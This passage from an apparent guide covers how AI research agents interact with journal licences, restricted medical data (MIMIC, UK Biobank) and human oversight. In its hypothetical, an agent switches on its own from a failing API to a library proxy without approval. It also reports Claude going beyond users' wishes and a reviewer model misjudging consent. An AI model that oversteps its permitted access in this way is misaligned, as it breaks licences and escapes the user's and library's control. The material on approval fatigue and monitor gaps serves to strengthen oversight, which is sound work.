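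Publishers seldom agree to a general permission without listing prohibited uses. Hansen and colleagues explain that the specific prohibitions override the general permission. Elsevier's 2024 licences, for example, prohibit "robots, spiders, crawlers or other automated downloading programs". Arguing that the agent is merely her tool doesn't help the student, because the clause bans automated downloading tools.

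Springer Nature's 2024 licence for Dutch universities treats one request per second as unlikely to burden the publisher's platforms during text and data mining. Claude Science makes requests at that rate. But the licence also forbids users to give third parties access to the material or to store it anywhere except on an "Internal Server". The agent could therefore fetch papers at an acceptable rate and still break the licence by sending them to a model.

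### Sending the text to a model

AI clauses are a recent addition to publisher licences. They permit, limit or forbid the use of licensed material with AI tools. A librarian's review, *AI license language with major publishers*, examined licences starting in 2024 from 22 publishers and found AI wording from only four: Elsevier, IEEE, Springer Nature and Wiley. The share is probably higher now, because Wolters Kluwer reports that library licensing managers have noticed a push for such clauses since 2023.

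Elsevier agreed to different terms with different customers, even in the same year:

| Customer | May a reader send an article to a commercial AI model? |
|---|---|
| Hungary | No, unless Elsevier agrees in writing |
| Oregon State University | Only in an environment hosted solely for the university, with no training and no sharing with a third party |
| Sweden | Only in an environment hosted solely for the institution or its users, with no training for a third party's benefit |
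| Canada | Limited portions for research, in a closed environment, if the provider keeps none of the text |
| Switzerland | Yes, if the provider agrees not to use the text to train or extend its tool, and other people can't get at it |

Under the Swiss wording, the provider counts as part of the reader's tool as long as it gives up any use of the content for its own purposes. The Oregon wording is harder to satisfy because the model must be hosted solely for the university. A company that serves the public from shared machines doesn't meet that condition, even if it never trains on anything. A dedicated system arranged by the university might qualify, but the student's personal subscription probably wouldn't.

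These conditions are also harder for an agent to meet than for a chatbot, because an agent may send the text to several companies. It might pass a paper to a sub-agent that runs on another company's model, or to an outside translation service. Each company would have to meet the licence's conditions, and the student may not know it is involved.

Other licences are stricter. Wiley's 2024 licence for German universities forbids readers to use any substantial part of an article as input for AI without written permission, and specifically mentions third-party plugins. Karafit (2025), a page for readers at Kenyon College, quotes the terms for the American Chemical Society's SciFinder database, which prohibit machine learning "or any other artificial intelligence purposes". According to American University's *May I upload library electronic resources into an AI tool or LLM?*, the university's licences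 forbid readers to upload articles even to AI tools it pays for, including Perplexity's Comet. Open-access articles and the AI features built into some library databases are exempt. An agent at American University could therefore find papers for the student but not read the subscribed ones.

### The 400 papers at Fribourg

Suppose that the student is at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, that all 400 papers come from Elsevier and Wiley, and that 100 are open access under a CC BY licence, which allows any reuse that credits the author, while the rest are closed. The university's *Restrictions on the use of electronic resources with artificial intelligence tools* summarises its terms with both publishers. It covers the use of papers with AI but not how readers may collect or store them, so the first and third rows of the table also draw on Elsevier's 2024 Swiss licence.

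| What the agent does | The 300 closed papers | The 100 CC BY papers |
|---|---|---|
| Fetches a paper | Elsevier forbids automated downloading, except under the licence's mining terms | Allowed |
| Sends the text to a model | Allowed if the tool doesn't train on the text, learn from it or absorb it | Allowed with any tool |
| Keeps a copy | Elsevier forbids systematic local storage beyond the permitted uses | Allowed |
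| Trains a model | Allowed in a secure environment that the user controls | Allowed |
| Publishes the output | Allowed for research and teaching if it doesn't reproduce the papers; no commercial use | Allowed, with credit |

The terms can therefore permit or forbid the same request depending on which version of the AI service she uses. Fribourg gives a "non-learning" business subscription to ChatGPT as an example of a permitted tool. If she sent the same paper to a version that learns from users' conversations, she would break the terms, even if both versions wrote the same summary.

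She can publish a literature review that the agent helped to write, with links to the closed papers, but not an appendix of paragraphs the agent pasted from them. Hansen and colleagues mention that some publishers have demanded the retraction of published research over alleged licence violations, and cite a paper on vaccine hesitancy as an example.

Open-access articles do not all permit the same uses. Elsevier and Wiley apply their rules for closed papers to articles under the more restrictive CC BY-NC-ND licence. University of Zurich's *AI and Licensed Full Texts* warns that even CC BY-ND, which allows commercial use, prohibits publishing an AI-generated adaptation of an article, although Swiss copyright law allows researchers to copy and analyse the article internally. An agent that sorts papers only into "free" and "paywalled" would miss these restrictions.

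Even if the student deletes her folder of PDFs at the end of the project, the text of the papers may remain in the agent's session history and the provider's logs. Elsevier's Canadian licence allows use with an outside AI tool only if the provider keeps no residual portions of the text. To comply, she would need to know how long the provider stores her conversations, including any copies it keeps for security.

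### Who pays for a reader's mistake

Libraries have usually avoided liability for what readers do if they took reasonable steps to prevent misuse. Under CRL's model licence, the library must not "knowingly permit" anyone other than an authorised user to use the material. Elsevier's Swiss licence protects the library unless it was negligent, committed wilful misconduct, or let the misuse continue after learning of it. If the student's agent sent 400 articles to a forbidden service without the library's knowledge, the university should avoid liability under either licence.

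Some publishers want universities to take more responsibility for their users. Hansen and colleagues describe a draft from the satellite-imagery company Planet Labs that would have made the university responsible for everything its users did "as if it had undertaken such acts" itself. Berkeley negotiated the clause away. Under a clause like that, the university would have to answer for the student's use of the agent whether the agent was her tool or a third party.

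A dispute over liability ended a national agreement in Finland. Until 2024, a contract between the consortium FinELib and the American Chemical Society (ACS), a major chemistry publisher, covered 17 universities. Tampere University (2024) announced in June 2024 that there would be no agreement for that year. It named the division of responsibilities as a major problem, along with the terms of use and data mining. Talks about 2025 also failed, and FinELib blamed "fundamental differences of views on the liability issues".

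ACS Publications' *Finland* gives a milder account, in which the talks ended amicably and the disagreement was about "shared liability" for keeping the publisher's content secure. ACS wanted customers to take reasonable steps against theft, manipulation and disruption of service. It offered to negotiate with each institution separately, and some have since signed their own agreements.

The consequences of excessive use under ACS's contracts can be severe. A sample agreement from ACS (2023) allows the publisher to block a university's network addresses, charge extra or cancel the whole contract if it decides "in its sole discretion" that use is excessive, though ACS prefers to settle such problems without blocking anyone. Neither side has mentioned AI agents as a cause of the Finnish dispute. Still, a university that accepts such terms takes on a larger risk once any of its students can start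 a bulk download by giving an agent a one-sentence instruction.

### When copyright law allows mining anyway

In some countries, copyright law gives researchers a right to mine that a licence can't remove.

| Rule | Who can use it | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Article 3 | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, for scientific research | No |
| EU directive, Article 4 | Anyone, for any purpose, unless the rightholder has opted out | Yes |
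| UK Act, section 29A | Anyone with lawful access, for non-commercial research | No |
| US fair use | Anyone whose use a court would consider fair | Usually |

The EU's 2019 copyright directive defines mining broadly, as automated analysis of digital text or data to generate information. An agent that reads 400 papers to find out what they say about coral bleaching seems to fit that definition. Under Article 7, publishers can't enforce contract terms that conflict with Article 3, so an Irish university could mine Elsevier's journals for scientific research despite the AI clause in its licence. Article 4 has no such protection against contract terms, and publishers can opt out of it if they have "expressly reserved" the use, according to the Council of the EU's summary.

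The student's university can rely on Article 3, but a commercial AI company can't, so it matters who is doing the mining. The directive's introductory recitals say that research organisations may rely on private partners to carry out mining, including with the partners' technology. That supports treating a hosted agent as the university's tool, but it doesn't give the company a right to keep the papers for its own products.

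Article 3 also requires lawful access. Under the recitals, a university's subscription gives lawful access to the people it covers, and open-access and freely available material also counts. The student qualifies while she is enrolled, but she wouldn't qualify by using a colleague's session cookie or a publisher key that still works after she has graduated. Publishers may also take the measures they need to protect their servers, so a reasonable rate limit would be enforceable even where a ban on mining would not.

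Wolters Kluwer warns that the university may be unable to rely on Article 7's protection if the law of a non-EU country governs the licence. Some licences avoid this problem. Mandatory Swedish law overrides the terms of Elsevier's Swedish licence, and Wiley's German licence preserves users' rights under German copyright law, despite its sweeping ban on AI.

In Britain, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act lets a person with lawful access copy a work for computational analysis if the sole purpose is non-commercial research. A contract term that forbids such copying is unenforceable. However, the researcher may not transfer the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's permission. If the agent analyses the papers on the student's laptop, the section should cover her. If it uploads them to a model provider, the publisher could argue that she has transferred them. A court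 might instead treat the provider's server as rented equipment, but the section's wording makes that less certain than under the EU directive.

American researchers rely on fair use, which depends on several factors, including the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the work. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) and *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court allowed the copying of millions of books to build searchable databases, partly because a search result doesn't replace the book. An agent that counts how often papers mention a chemical is close to those cases. Fair use is harder to argue if the agent writes summaries so thorough that they might replace the papers.

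A licence can usually take these rights away. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), another appeals court held that copyright law doesn't prevent a contract between two parties from restricting what one of them may do. Hansen and colleagues count three federal appeals courts that still follow this rule strictly and several that have criticised it. They think legal challenges to the terms of public websites have some promise, but for library licences they see more promise in better negotiation. Michigan State University's *Use of MSU-licensed Electronic Resources with Artificial Intelligence Tools* states that the university's licences take precedence over fair use.

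American law also generally forbids breaking technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers have an exemption for mining films and e-books, but for e-books the university must own the copies or have a licence with no time limit. That rules out journals the library subscribes to by the year. An agent that bypasses a publisher's access controls therefore can't count on the exemption, and could also run into the computer-misuse problems described earlier.

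### Rulings and reforms since 2025

Recent court cases have mostly concerned companies that train AI models. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge in California held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. How a copy was obtained can therefore matter in the United States as well, even though fair use doesn't formally require lawful access. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI over song lyrics that its models had memorised, and held that the mining exceptions didn't cover that kind of copying. The ruling suggests a legal risk for researchers who want to release a model they have trained on journal articles, but it matters less to those whose agents only read the articles.

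Governments have not settled whether copyright law permits AI training. Jurcys and Fenwick (2026) report in *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* that the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to let the courts decide whether such training is fair use. The British government backed away from its own copyright plans the same month, after an outcry. Neither step changes what a library licence may forbid.

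Proposals in the EU are closer to the student's problem. Senftleben, Szkalej and Valk (2026) propose protecting knowledge institutions from liability when they act in good faith, along with measures against unfair contract terms. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for wider access to knowledge, told the EU in June in its *Submission to the Call for Evidence* (2026) that researchers still face legal uncertainty when they share material across borders. COMMUNIA also funded the research by Senftleben and colleagues.

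American universities can also buy some of the missing rights. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licences on behalf of many publishers, added internal AI use to its annual licence for higher education from 1 July (CCC, 2026). The licence could help a university whose publisher contracts don't mention AI. Libraries object to paying for rights they believe fair use already gives them.

### What publishers fear and how libraries reply

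Publishers restrict AI for several reasons. *Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, Samberg and Zimmerman's guide for librarians who negotiate licences, lists the fear that articles will leak from behind the paywall, that somebody will build a competing product, and that a public AI model will learn from the content. Some vendors have also promised the original publishers that they will forbid AI use, and some want to charge for it separately.

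Publishers and libraries also worry about overloaded servers. Authors Alliance's *Library and Archives 101*, a March 2026 essay, describes how librarians at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill tried one defence after another against AI crawlers, which kept changing their network addresses and disguising their software. The librarians limited the traffic whatever visitors wanted the material for. A publisher could limit an agent's traffic in the same way without banning AI research.

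Libraries mainly reply that a separate ban on AI is unnecessary because licences already forbid readers to share articles or build competing products. The University of California adds that publishers must allow mining for research in the EU and could offer the same rights in the United States. Samberg and Zimmerman argue that copyright protects an author's wording but not the facts in an article, and that universities license journals so that scholars can learn those facts.

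In *Artificial Intelligence Part 4*, Samberg describes a publisher that wanted to forbid a university to train any AI tool that outsiders could use. Such a broad ban would have stopped chemists from releasing a model they trained in 2017 on 12,000 papers to predict the results of chemical reactions, even though the model couldn't reproduce the papers.

The libraries' argument is convincing for projects like this, where researchers know what they are copying and where it goes. It is weaker for agents, because a ban on sharing works best when the reader knows she is sharing, and an agent may send a paper to another company without her noticing. But an AI clause wouldn't necessarily prevent that either, because the publisher can't see what happens on her laptop after the download. VALE, a consortium of New Jersey libraries, follows the principle that AI clauses shouldn't restrict readers in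 ways that are "fundamentally unenforceable".

Berkeley's model wording is meant to address publishers' fears without banning AI use. It allows readers to use licensed material with AI unless this would create a competing commercial product, unreasonably disrupt the publisher's service, or redistribute the original material to third parties. It also requires reasonable security. If a publisher wants more protection against outside generative AI tools, the library can offer an extra condition that the tools run in a closed environment solely for the university or its users.

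The student could use her agent under the basic wording as long as sending a paper to the model's provider doesn't count as redistributing it to a third party. The extra condition would probably exclude her personal AI subscription, in which case she would have to run a model on her own or the university's machines, or have the agent find the papers and then read them herself. Samberg and Zimmerman acknowledge that such terms may not help readers much if their university has no business licences for the AI tools they use.

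## Research data released under data-use agreements

Restricted datasets describe people, such as hospital patients, so the custodian (the organisation that holds the data) gives access only to named researchers, after training or a review. These researchers must accept a data-use agreement, a contract that sets out who may use the data, how, and for what purpose. A university's journal licence, by contrast, covers all its students and staff and mainly protects the publisher's business.

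PhysioNet, an American repository for medical research data, distributes MIMIC, a large collection of de-identified hospital records. Each researcher who wants access must submit a report of their training and sign the data-use agreement. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains that team members can't share the data with each other, and a teacher can't share it with a class. A doctoral student can't use her supervisor's PhysioNet login, even though they can both read the same journal through the library.

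Data-use agreements may permit broad or narrow purposes. PhysioNet allows any lawful scientific research, while UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic data on 500,000 British volunteers, approves individual projects. Under UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions*, a researcher can't reuse a copy that a colleague at the same institution downloaded for a different project. An agent that searches a shared university disk could easily find such a copy. In a report on a data breach inquiry, UK Biobank (2026) estimates that it let about 1,500 institutions download data before August 2024. About 700 institutions whose contracts have ended have not confirmed that they deleted their copies.

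### Disclosure without publication

An agent whose model runs on a provider's servers (a hosted model) sends the provider whatever it reads. If the agent opens a patient's record, the provider receives a copy, even if the researcher publishes nothing and only she sees the agent's answer. The provider is not a party to her data-use agreement with the custodian. A credential broker wouldn't prevent this disclosure, because it hides the password from the model but still delivers the records.

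Removing patients' names reduces the risk of re-identification but doesn't eliminate it. UK Biobank knows of no participant who has been re-identified without their cooperation. Its oversight committee still wants a statistical analysis of the risk that accounts for the latest AI models, and mentions Anthropic's Claude and Mythos. The committee also sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records.

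Custodians also use outside companies to handle data, so the objection to a model provider can't simply be that it is an outside company. For example, an American software company provides UK Biobank's analysis platform, which runs on cloud servers in Britain. But UK Biobank chose its suppliers and has contracts with them, whereas a researcher who connects an agent chooses the model provider herself, perhaps by accepting consumer terms. A custodian could approve a model provider as it approves a cloud supplier.

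### The rules of three custodians

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to many collections of human genomic data. Its 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, bars researchers from passing this data to any person or organisation not named in their access request, unless NIH approves in writing. Entering the data into prompts for "public generative AI tools (e.g., third party tools)" breaks that rule. An AI provider under a private contract with a hospital would still be an organisation that the access request doesn't name, even if the hospital argued that the service isn't "public", a term the notice doesn't define.

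NIH also treats a generative model that a researcher trains on the data as a derivative of it. The researcher may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and must delete it when the project closes. NIH promised further guidance, and in its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) it asked how developers could prevent leaks from such models.

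PhysioNet first addressed the use of its restricted data with online AI services in April 2023, in *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*. It told researchers not to send MIMIC data to ChatGPT or through companies' APIs, but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service if they opted out of human review.

PhysioNet no longer recommends any particular service. Its *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) strongly recommends running the model locally. Anyone who uses a cloud service instead must verify that the provider doesn't retain the data, train on it or let people review it. PhysioNet warns that a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because the provider's logs and caches can still hold copies. It tells researchers not to use a service if they can't fully verify its practices. Few researchers could meet that condition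 if it is taken literally, since they can read a provider's contract but can't inspect its servers.

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* forbids researchers from putting participant-level data (records of individual people) into a publicly available generative model. It also forbids them from enabling this "however inadvertently", so a researcher whose agent sends the records can't use lack of intent as an excuse.

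UK Biobank's rule on location is stricter. Researchers must analyse the data on its online platform and may take out only summary results, such as graphs and averages. It used to grant exemptions to researchers who needed software or computing power that the platform lacked. By July 2026 it had stopped accepting new requests, according to UK Biobank's *Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data?* (2026). Existing exemptions expire by the end of 2026.

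These rules apply when a researcher uses an AI agent, even though none of them mentions agents, because they depend on who receives the data and not on what software sent it. It is less clear whether giving an agent the login breaks the rules if no data reaches the provider. In PhysioNet's agreement, the researcher promises not to share access "with anyone else", and an agent that runs on her laptop is arguably just software, like a spreadsheet program. Giving the login to an agent in a company's cloud looks much more like sharing access, because the company's machines can then open the data.

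### A query on hospital records

Suppose an approved researcher asks an agent on her laptop how many MIMIC patients over seventy developed kidney failure within two days of arriving with sepsis. The agent uses a hosted model under ordinary consumer terms.

It doesn't need her password. PhysioNet (2026) offers a command-line tool that she signs in to once, by approving a short code in her browser. Later downloads use her account, whether she or an agent on the same laptop types the command. PhysioNet's *Latest News* lists other commands that show a dataset's tables, its columns and sample rows. The job might go like this:

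| What the agent does | What leaves her laptop for the model provider | PhysioNet term it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the stored login | Nothing about patients | No sharing of access |
| Lists the tables and columns | Their names | None |
| Displays a few rows to see how the dates are written | Those patients' records | No sending data to third parties, including through an API |
| Downloads the files | Nothing, unless the agent opens them | Reasonable care to keep the data secure |
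| Runs code that counts the matching patients | The code and the total, plus any records in an error message | No sending data to third parties, if records appear |
| Reads clinical notes to settle doubtful cases | The full text of the notes | No sending data to third parties |
| Saves a transcript of its work | Any records in the transcript, if the provider stores it | Zero retention; care to keep the data secure |

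The first clear breach comes when the agent displays the sample rows. She may not notice, because looking at a few rows is how most people begin an analysis.

The count doesn't require any disclosure. The model could write the code from the column names, the laptop could run it, and only the total would go back to the provider. To make this reliable, she would need software that keeps rows and detailed error messages away from the model. The clinical notes are harder, because the model can't judge a doubtful case without reading the text.

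### Local models, private contracts and secure environments

The same job could be acceptable if the model ran somewhere else, but the answer also depends on the custodian:

| Where the model runs | PhysioNet | NIH | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's servers, on consumer terms | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Provider's servers, with no retention, training or human review | Possible, if she can verify the provider's practices | Needs NIH's written approval if the access request doesn't name the provider | Forbidden for data on the platform, because the records can't leave it |
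| Her own computer | Recommended | Consistent with the ban on sharing | Only for data she may still keep from an earlier download or exemption |

A local model is the simplest solution for MIMIC because the records go only from her disk to a program on the same machine. However, every part of the agent has to be local, because a clinical note leaves the laptop if the agent passes it to a web search or a hosted sub-agent. Small models may also be worse at staying within limits, as two were in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

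A private contract lowers the risk by requiring the provider to delete the records it receives, so it should have nothing left to leak, train on or show to its staff. PhysioNet may accept this, but under NIH's rule a promise to delete the records doesn't replace NIH's approval for the provider to receive them.

The third option is a secure research environment, where researchers analyse the data on computers the custodian controls. Many British custodians follow the Five Safes framework, which covers data, people, projects, setting and outputs. Our Future Health's *The 5 principles that keep our volunteers’ data safe* describes an "airlock" where staff check each file a researcher wants to take out, and release only anonymised findings. If both the agent and its model ran inside the environment, she could get her count without sending any patient's record to an AI company.

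But the custodian may not let the model in. UK LLC runs a secure environment for data from long-term population studies. In December 2025, UK LLC (2025) allowed researchers to request to bring in AI models. UK LLC now bans pre-trained models from entering "under any circumstances", and no AI model may leave. Every language model capable of running an agent is pre-trained, so the policy in effect excludes agents. UK Biobank is less restrictive about AI methods but is adding controls on uploads from untrusted sources, according to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*

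An airlock also checks only files. If the researcher views records in a browser with a built-in agent like Perplexity's Comet, the agent may send screenshots of them to its maker's servers without passing through the airlock. To prevent this, the custodian would have to control the researcher's computer or browser, or rely on her to keep the agent switched off.

### The UK Biobank breach

The best-documented recent breach involved people using other people's logins. On 14 April 2026, an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was offering its data on Xianyu, a Chinese online marketplace. UK Biobank found three listings that appeared to offer participants' records, including one that covered all 500,000 people.

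In two of the three cases, the project's lead researcher told UK Biobank that someone who wasn't registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. One of these users was a postgraduate and the other a temporary employee. The origin of the third listing is still unclear. UK Biobank believes nobody bought the data, but it relied heavily on what the institutions told it and couldn't verify this independently.

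The platform accepted the logins because they were valid. It had blocked downloads of the original data files since 2024, but it let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether those files contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes the people involved altered the data and then exported it this way. An agent could do the same by accident if it merged two tables, saved them as "results" and downloaded them because its other tools were on a laptop.

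UK Biobank banned the investigators and institutions involved. On 23 April, it also closed the platform to everyone, stopped all running analyses, and notified 28,582 researchers by email. Some faced missing thesis deadlines. The closure affected far more people than a publisher does when it cuts off a university over one reader's downloads.

In *UKB-RAP* (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins, set out a plan to reopen the platform in phases from September. At first, researchers would be unable to download any results. Staff would then check a limited number by hand, and an automated system would take over by early 2027. UK Biobank estimates that checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would also review the identity, qualifications and data management of researchers and their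 institutions. The phased reopening is now under way, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a briefing on 16 December about what they can take off the platform.

Researchers also leak records by accident when they publish code, as many journals require, with data still in the files. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* requires researchers to check new files with an audit tool before posting code on GitHub. UK Biobank searches public repositories every day and uses a "multi-agent AI solution" to assess whether suspicious ones expose real participants. Penalties include permanent bans, so a researcher whose agent publishes a notebook containing participants' records could lose access to the data.

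There is no publicly known case of a researcher's AI agent causing a restricted-data breach, or of a custodian penalising someone for using such an agent, but a breach of this kind could easily go unnoticed. UK Biobank was already monitoring the internet for its data in April, but it learned of the Xianyu listings only from a tip-off. A few records in a prompt to a model provider would be much harder to find, because they wouldn't appear on any public website.

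## Human oversight of agents that hold credentials

If an agent has sent a few patients' records to its model provider, a log of its actions is probably the best evidence, but someone has to keep the log and read it. Technical limits can't replace this human oversight. A broker refuses requests that break its rules, but people have to decide what the rules are and when the agent should lose its access.

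Organisations know how to control staff who hold valuable access, but not all of those methods work for software. Shajari points out that an employee may hold back from something they are formally authorised to do because it seems wrong in the circumstances. Unlike an employee, an agent also has no career or reputation to lose, so somebody has to exercise that judgement for it.

### Before the agent starts

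Each credential needs a named owner who knows what it is for, receives the warning emails and can cancel it. A shared mailbox is not a suitable owner, because everyone who reads it can assume someone else is handling the problem. The student could own the token for her literature agent. If the whole lab used the agent, her supervisor would be a better owner, because students graduate.

The owner's name goes into a register of agents and their access. The entry for her agent might identify the publisher's API token, the broker that holds it, the 400-paper job, the date her access ends, and a second person who can revoke the token if she is away. The register should never contain the token itself.

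A complete register would be enormous. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of companies that found 144 non-human identities, such as the accounts and keys that software uses, for every human one. At that ratio, a university with 5,000 staff would have 720,000. Few would belong to AI agents, but nobody could keep such a list by hand. It makes more sense to start with agents that reach licensed journals, restricted data or paid services.

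The register will also miss agents that nobody reports. NIST notes that a central record is hard to keep when agents run on people's own computers. The library won't hear about the student's agent unless she has a reason to report it, and the best reason would be getting a working API token the day she registers. NIST says that for consumer agents the "secure path" must also be the "easy path", and the same seems true for agents run by doctoral students.

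Someone then has to check the licence before the agent's first download. The student can't be expected to interpret a dozen contracts, and a librarian can't examine every student's agent. But the library can review each licence once and publish the answers, as Fribourg does for Elsevier and Wiley. She needs to know:

- which route software may use, and how fast;
- whether the text may go to a hosted model, and on what conditions;
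- how long she and the model's provider may keep copies;
- what she may publish.

Whether an agent may access a document and whether it may transmit that document need separate answers because, as Zhou and Zhang explain, permission at one boundary doesn't establish permission at the next. If a librarian tells a student that "the API is fine", the student may reasonably think this covers the whole job, when it covers only the download.

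### How people respond to approval requests

A running agent may need permission for something its original instructions didn't cover. Zhou and Zhang call the user's explicit confirmation of a sensitive action an approval. An approval protects the user only if she considers the request before agreeing.

The best evidence on whether people do so comes from programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code. Its manual mode asks for approval before the agent runs most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates alone don't show carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful person would have accepted them too.

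Anthropic commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew it was a study but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one permission request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

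Fatigue explains only part of this, because about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may not have understood it, or may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. People protecting their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also published the figures to support a change to its product. Still, even if people caught dangerous commands three times as often with their own accounts, they would approve more than half of them.

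Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. The higher rate suggests that they read the plans. It doesn't show that they spot dangers, because some users probably just dislike the proposed approach.

People also change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* examined millions of interactions with its models. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users as stepping in when something looks unusual.

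This could be a sensible way to supervise an agent, since a person who isn't constantly answering requests can focus more on the overall direction of the work. But it depends on someone being there to interrupt the agent, which a student can't do while asleep.

An automated reviewer may be better than a tired person at checking single actions. Claude Code's auto mode uses a second AI model to check riskier actions before they take effect. In the experiment, it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have raised the total only slightly, to 943, while interrupting people a great many times.

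The automated reviewer is weaker at judging consent. When Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the reviewer missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. If the student told her agent to "get the rest of the papers", a reviewer could wrongly treat this as permission to use the library proxy.

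Many people are no longer asked to approve each step an agent takes. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

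### Which steps need a person

The student could approve every step, approve only the steps that are irreversible or might break a licence, or check a sample of the agent's work afterwards.

| Approach | Her decisions in the 400-paper job | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every step | At least 400 | She can stop any bad step before it happens | She will probably stop reading the requests |
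| Approve selected steps | One plan and a few exceptions | She has time to think about each one | A harmful step may not be on the list |
| Review a sample | None during the job, perhaps 20 afterwards | She sees how the agent behaves in practice | She can't recall text that has already gone out |

Approving 400 downloads at ten seconds each would take 67 minutes, while the downloads themselves take the agent less than seven minutes. If the agent first asked to use the proxy when it reached article 213, that request would come after more than 200 others. By then, her chance of noticing it might be close to the testers' 5% refusal rate.

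Random sampling is more likely to catch repeated violations than a single one. Suppose a reviewer checks 20 of an agent's 400 downloads at random. If the agent fetched 20 papers by a forbidden route, the reviewer has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one of them. If it did so only once, the chance is 5%. The reviewer should use software to search the whole log for anything it can recognise, such as the route, and sample only for questions that need judgement.

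Approving selected steps is probably the best of the three for this job, with a search of the log afterwards. She would approve the plan, and the agent would then ask before it:

- uses a credential or route that isn't in the plan;
- sends articles or data to a new recipient;
- accepts new terms or spends money;
- publishes, overwrites or deletes anything that she can't easily restore.

The evidence for this is indirect because it comes from programmers. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of researchers approving access to journals or patient data.

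NIST warns that people learn to click "allow" by reflex when agents ask for approval too often, and compares this to an attack in which criminals flood someone's phone with login requests until they accept one. It points to approved "flight plans" as one remedy. Approvals should also be specific. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called SUDP that ties each approval to a standard description of one operation. A separate program holds the credential and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

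The person who approves a step must also have the right to approve it. The student can decide whether to spend her own money, but she can't give her agent permission to send Wiley's articles to a translation service if the licence forbids it. The library, and perhaps the publisher, would have to decide that. Similarly, only the custodian can approve a new recipient for restricted data. If the agent shows an "approve" button to someone without that right, their click may make the breach look authorised when it isn't.

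### What a useful log entry contains

Suppose nobody restricted the student's agent to the API. The agent fetches 212 papers through the API, which begins to fail at 02:14, and then switches to the proxy for the other 188. At one paper a second, the proxy downloads take just over three minutes. In the morning, the publisher complains to the library about a burst of downloads.

A useful log would have an entry like this for each paper:

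| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Person | Student 4821 |
| Agent | Literature agent, with its model version, settings and the number of this run |
| Credential | Library proxy session, under a label that can't be used to log in |
| Service | The publisher's journal platform |
| Action and result | Downloaded article 213; 2 MB received |
| Time | 02:14:07, with the time zone |
| Purpose | Coral-bleaching review, job 17 |
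| Permission | Plan approved the previous evening; no approval for the proxy |

The librarian can select the entries for that proxy session and see that one reader's agent made all 188 downloads. She can tell the publisher that nobody stole a password and that the job has finished, which is a good argument for restoring everyone else's access. She can also see from the failed API calls just before 02:14 why the agent changed route. If the agent also logged each time it sent text to a model, a security officer can list which papers' text left the student's laptop.

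The last row of the table is worth the extra effort because the proxy's log would show the librarian the username and the times, but not the failed API calls or the plan that the student approved. *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance*, a page from the industry group NHI Management Group, also recommends recording an agent's permissions, the information it received and any human approval.

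A log that records only the agent's name isn't enough to investigate an incident. Otsuka and colleagues explain that the same agent configuration can run as thousands of copies at once, and that the same model can give different outputs for the same input. An investigator who reruns the job may therefore see the agent behave perfectly, so the record has to come from the original run.

The broker or another separate program should write the log, and the agent should not have permission to edit it. The purpose field still depends on what the student or her agent entered, but it can help the librarian find related requests.

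A detailed log also records what somebody reads, which is a serious drawback for a library, since libraries normally try to keep readers' habits private. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asks what identifying agents means for the people they act for. A library could store article titles separately from names, let only a few staff match the two after a complaint, and delete the records after a fixed period. Standards for such logs are at an early stage. Flanagan reports that the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco included a session on tracing delegation and interactions between agents.

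### Review, revocation and notice

The owner should review an agent's access on a fixed date and whenever something important changes, such as the licence, the project or the owner's job. The log makes this fairly quick, because she can compare the agent's permissions with those it has used and remove any it hasn't.

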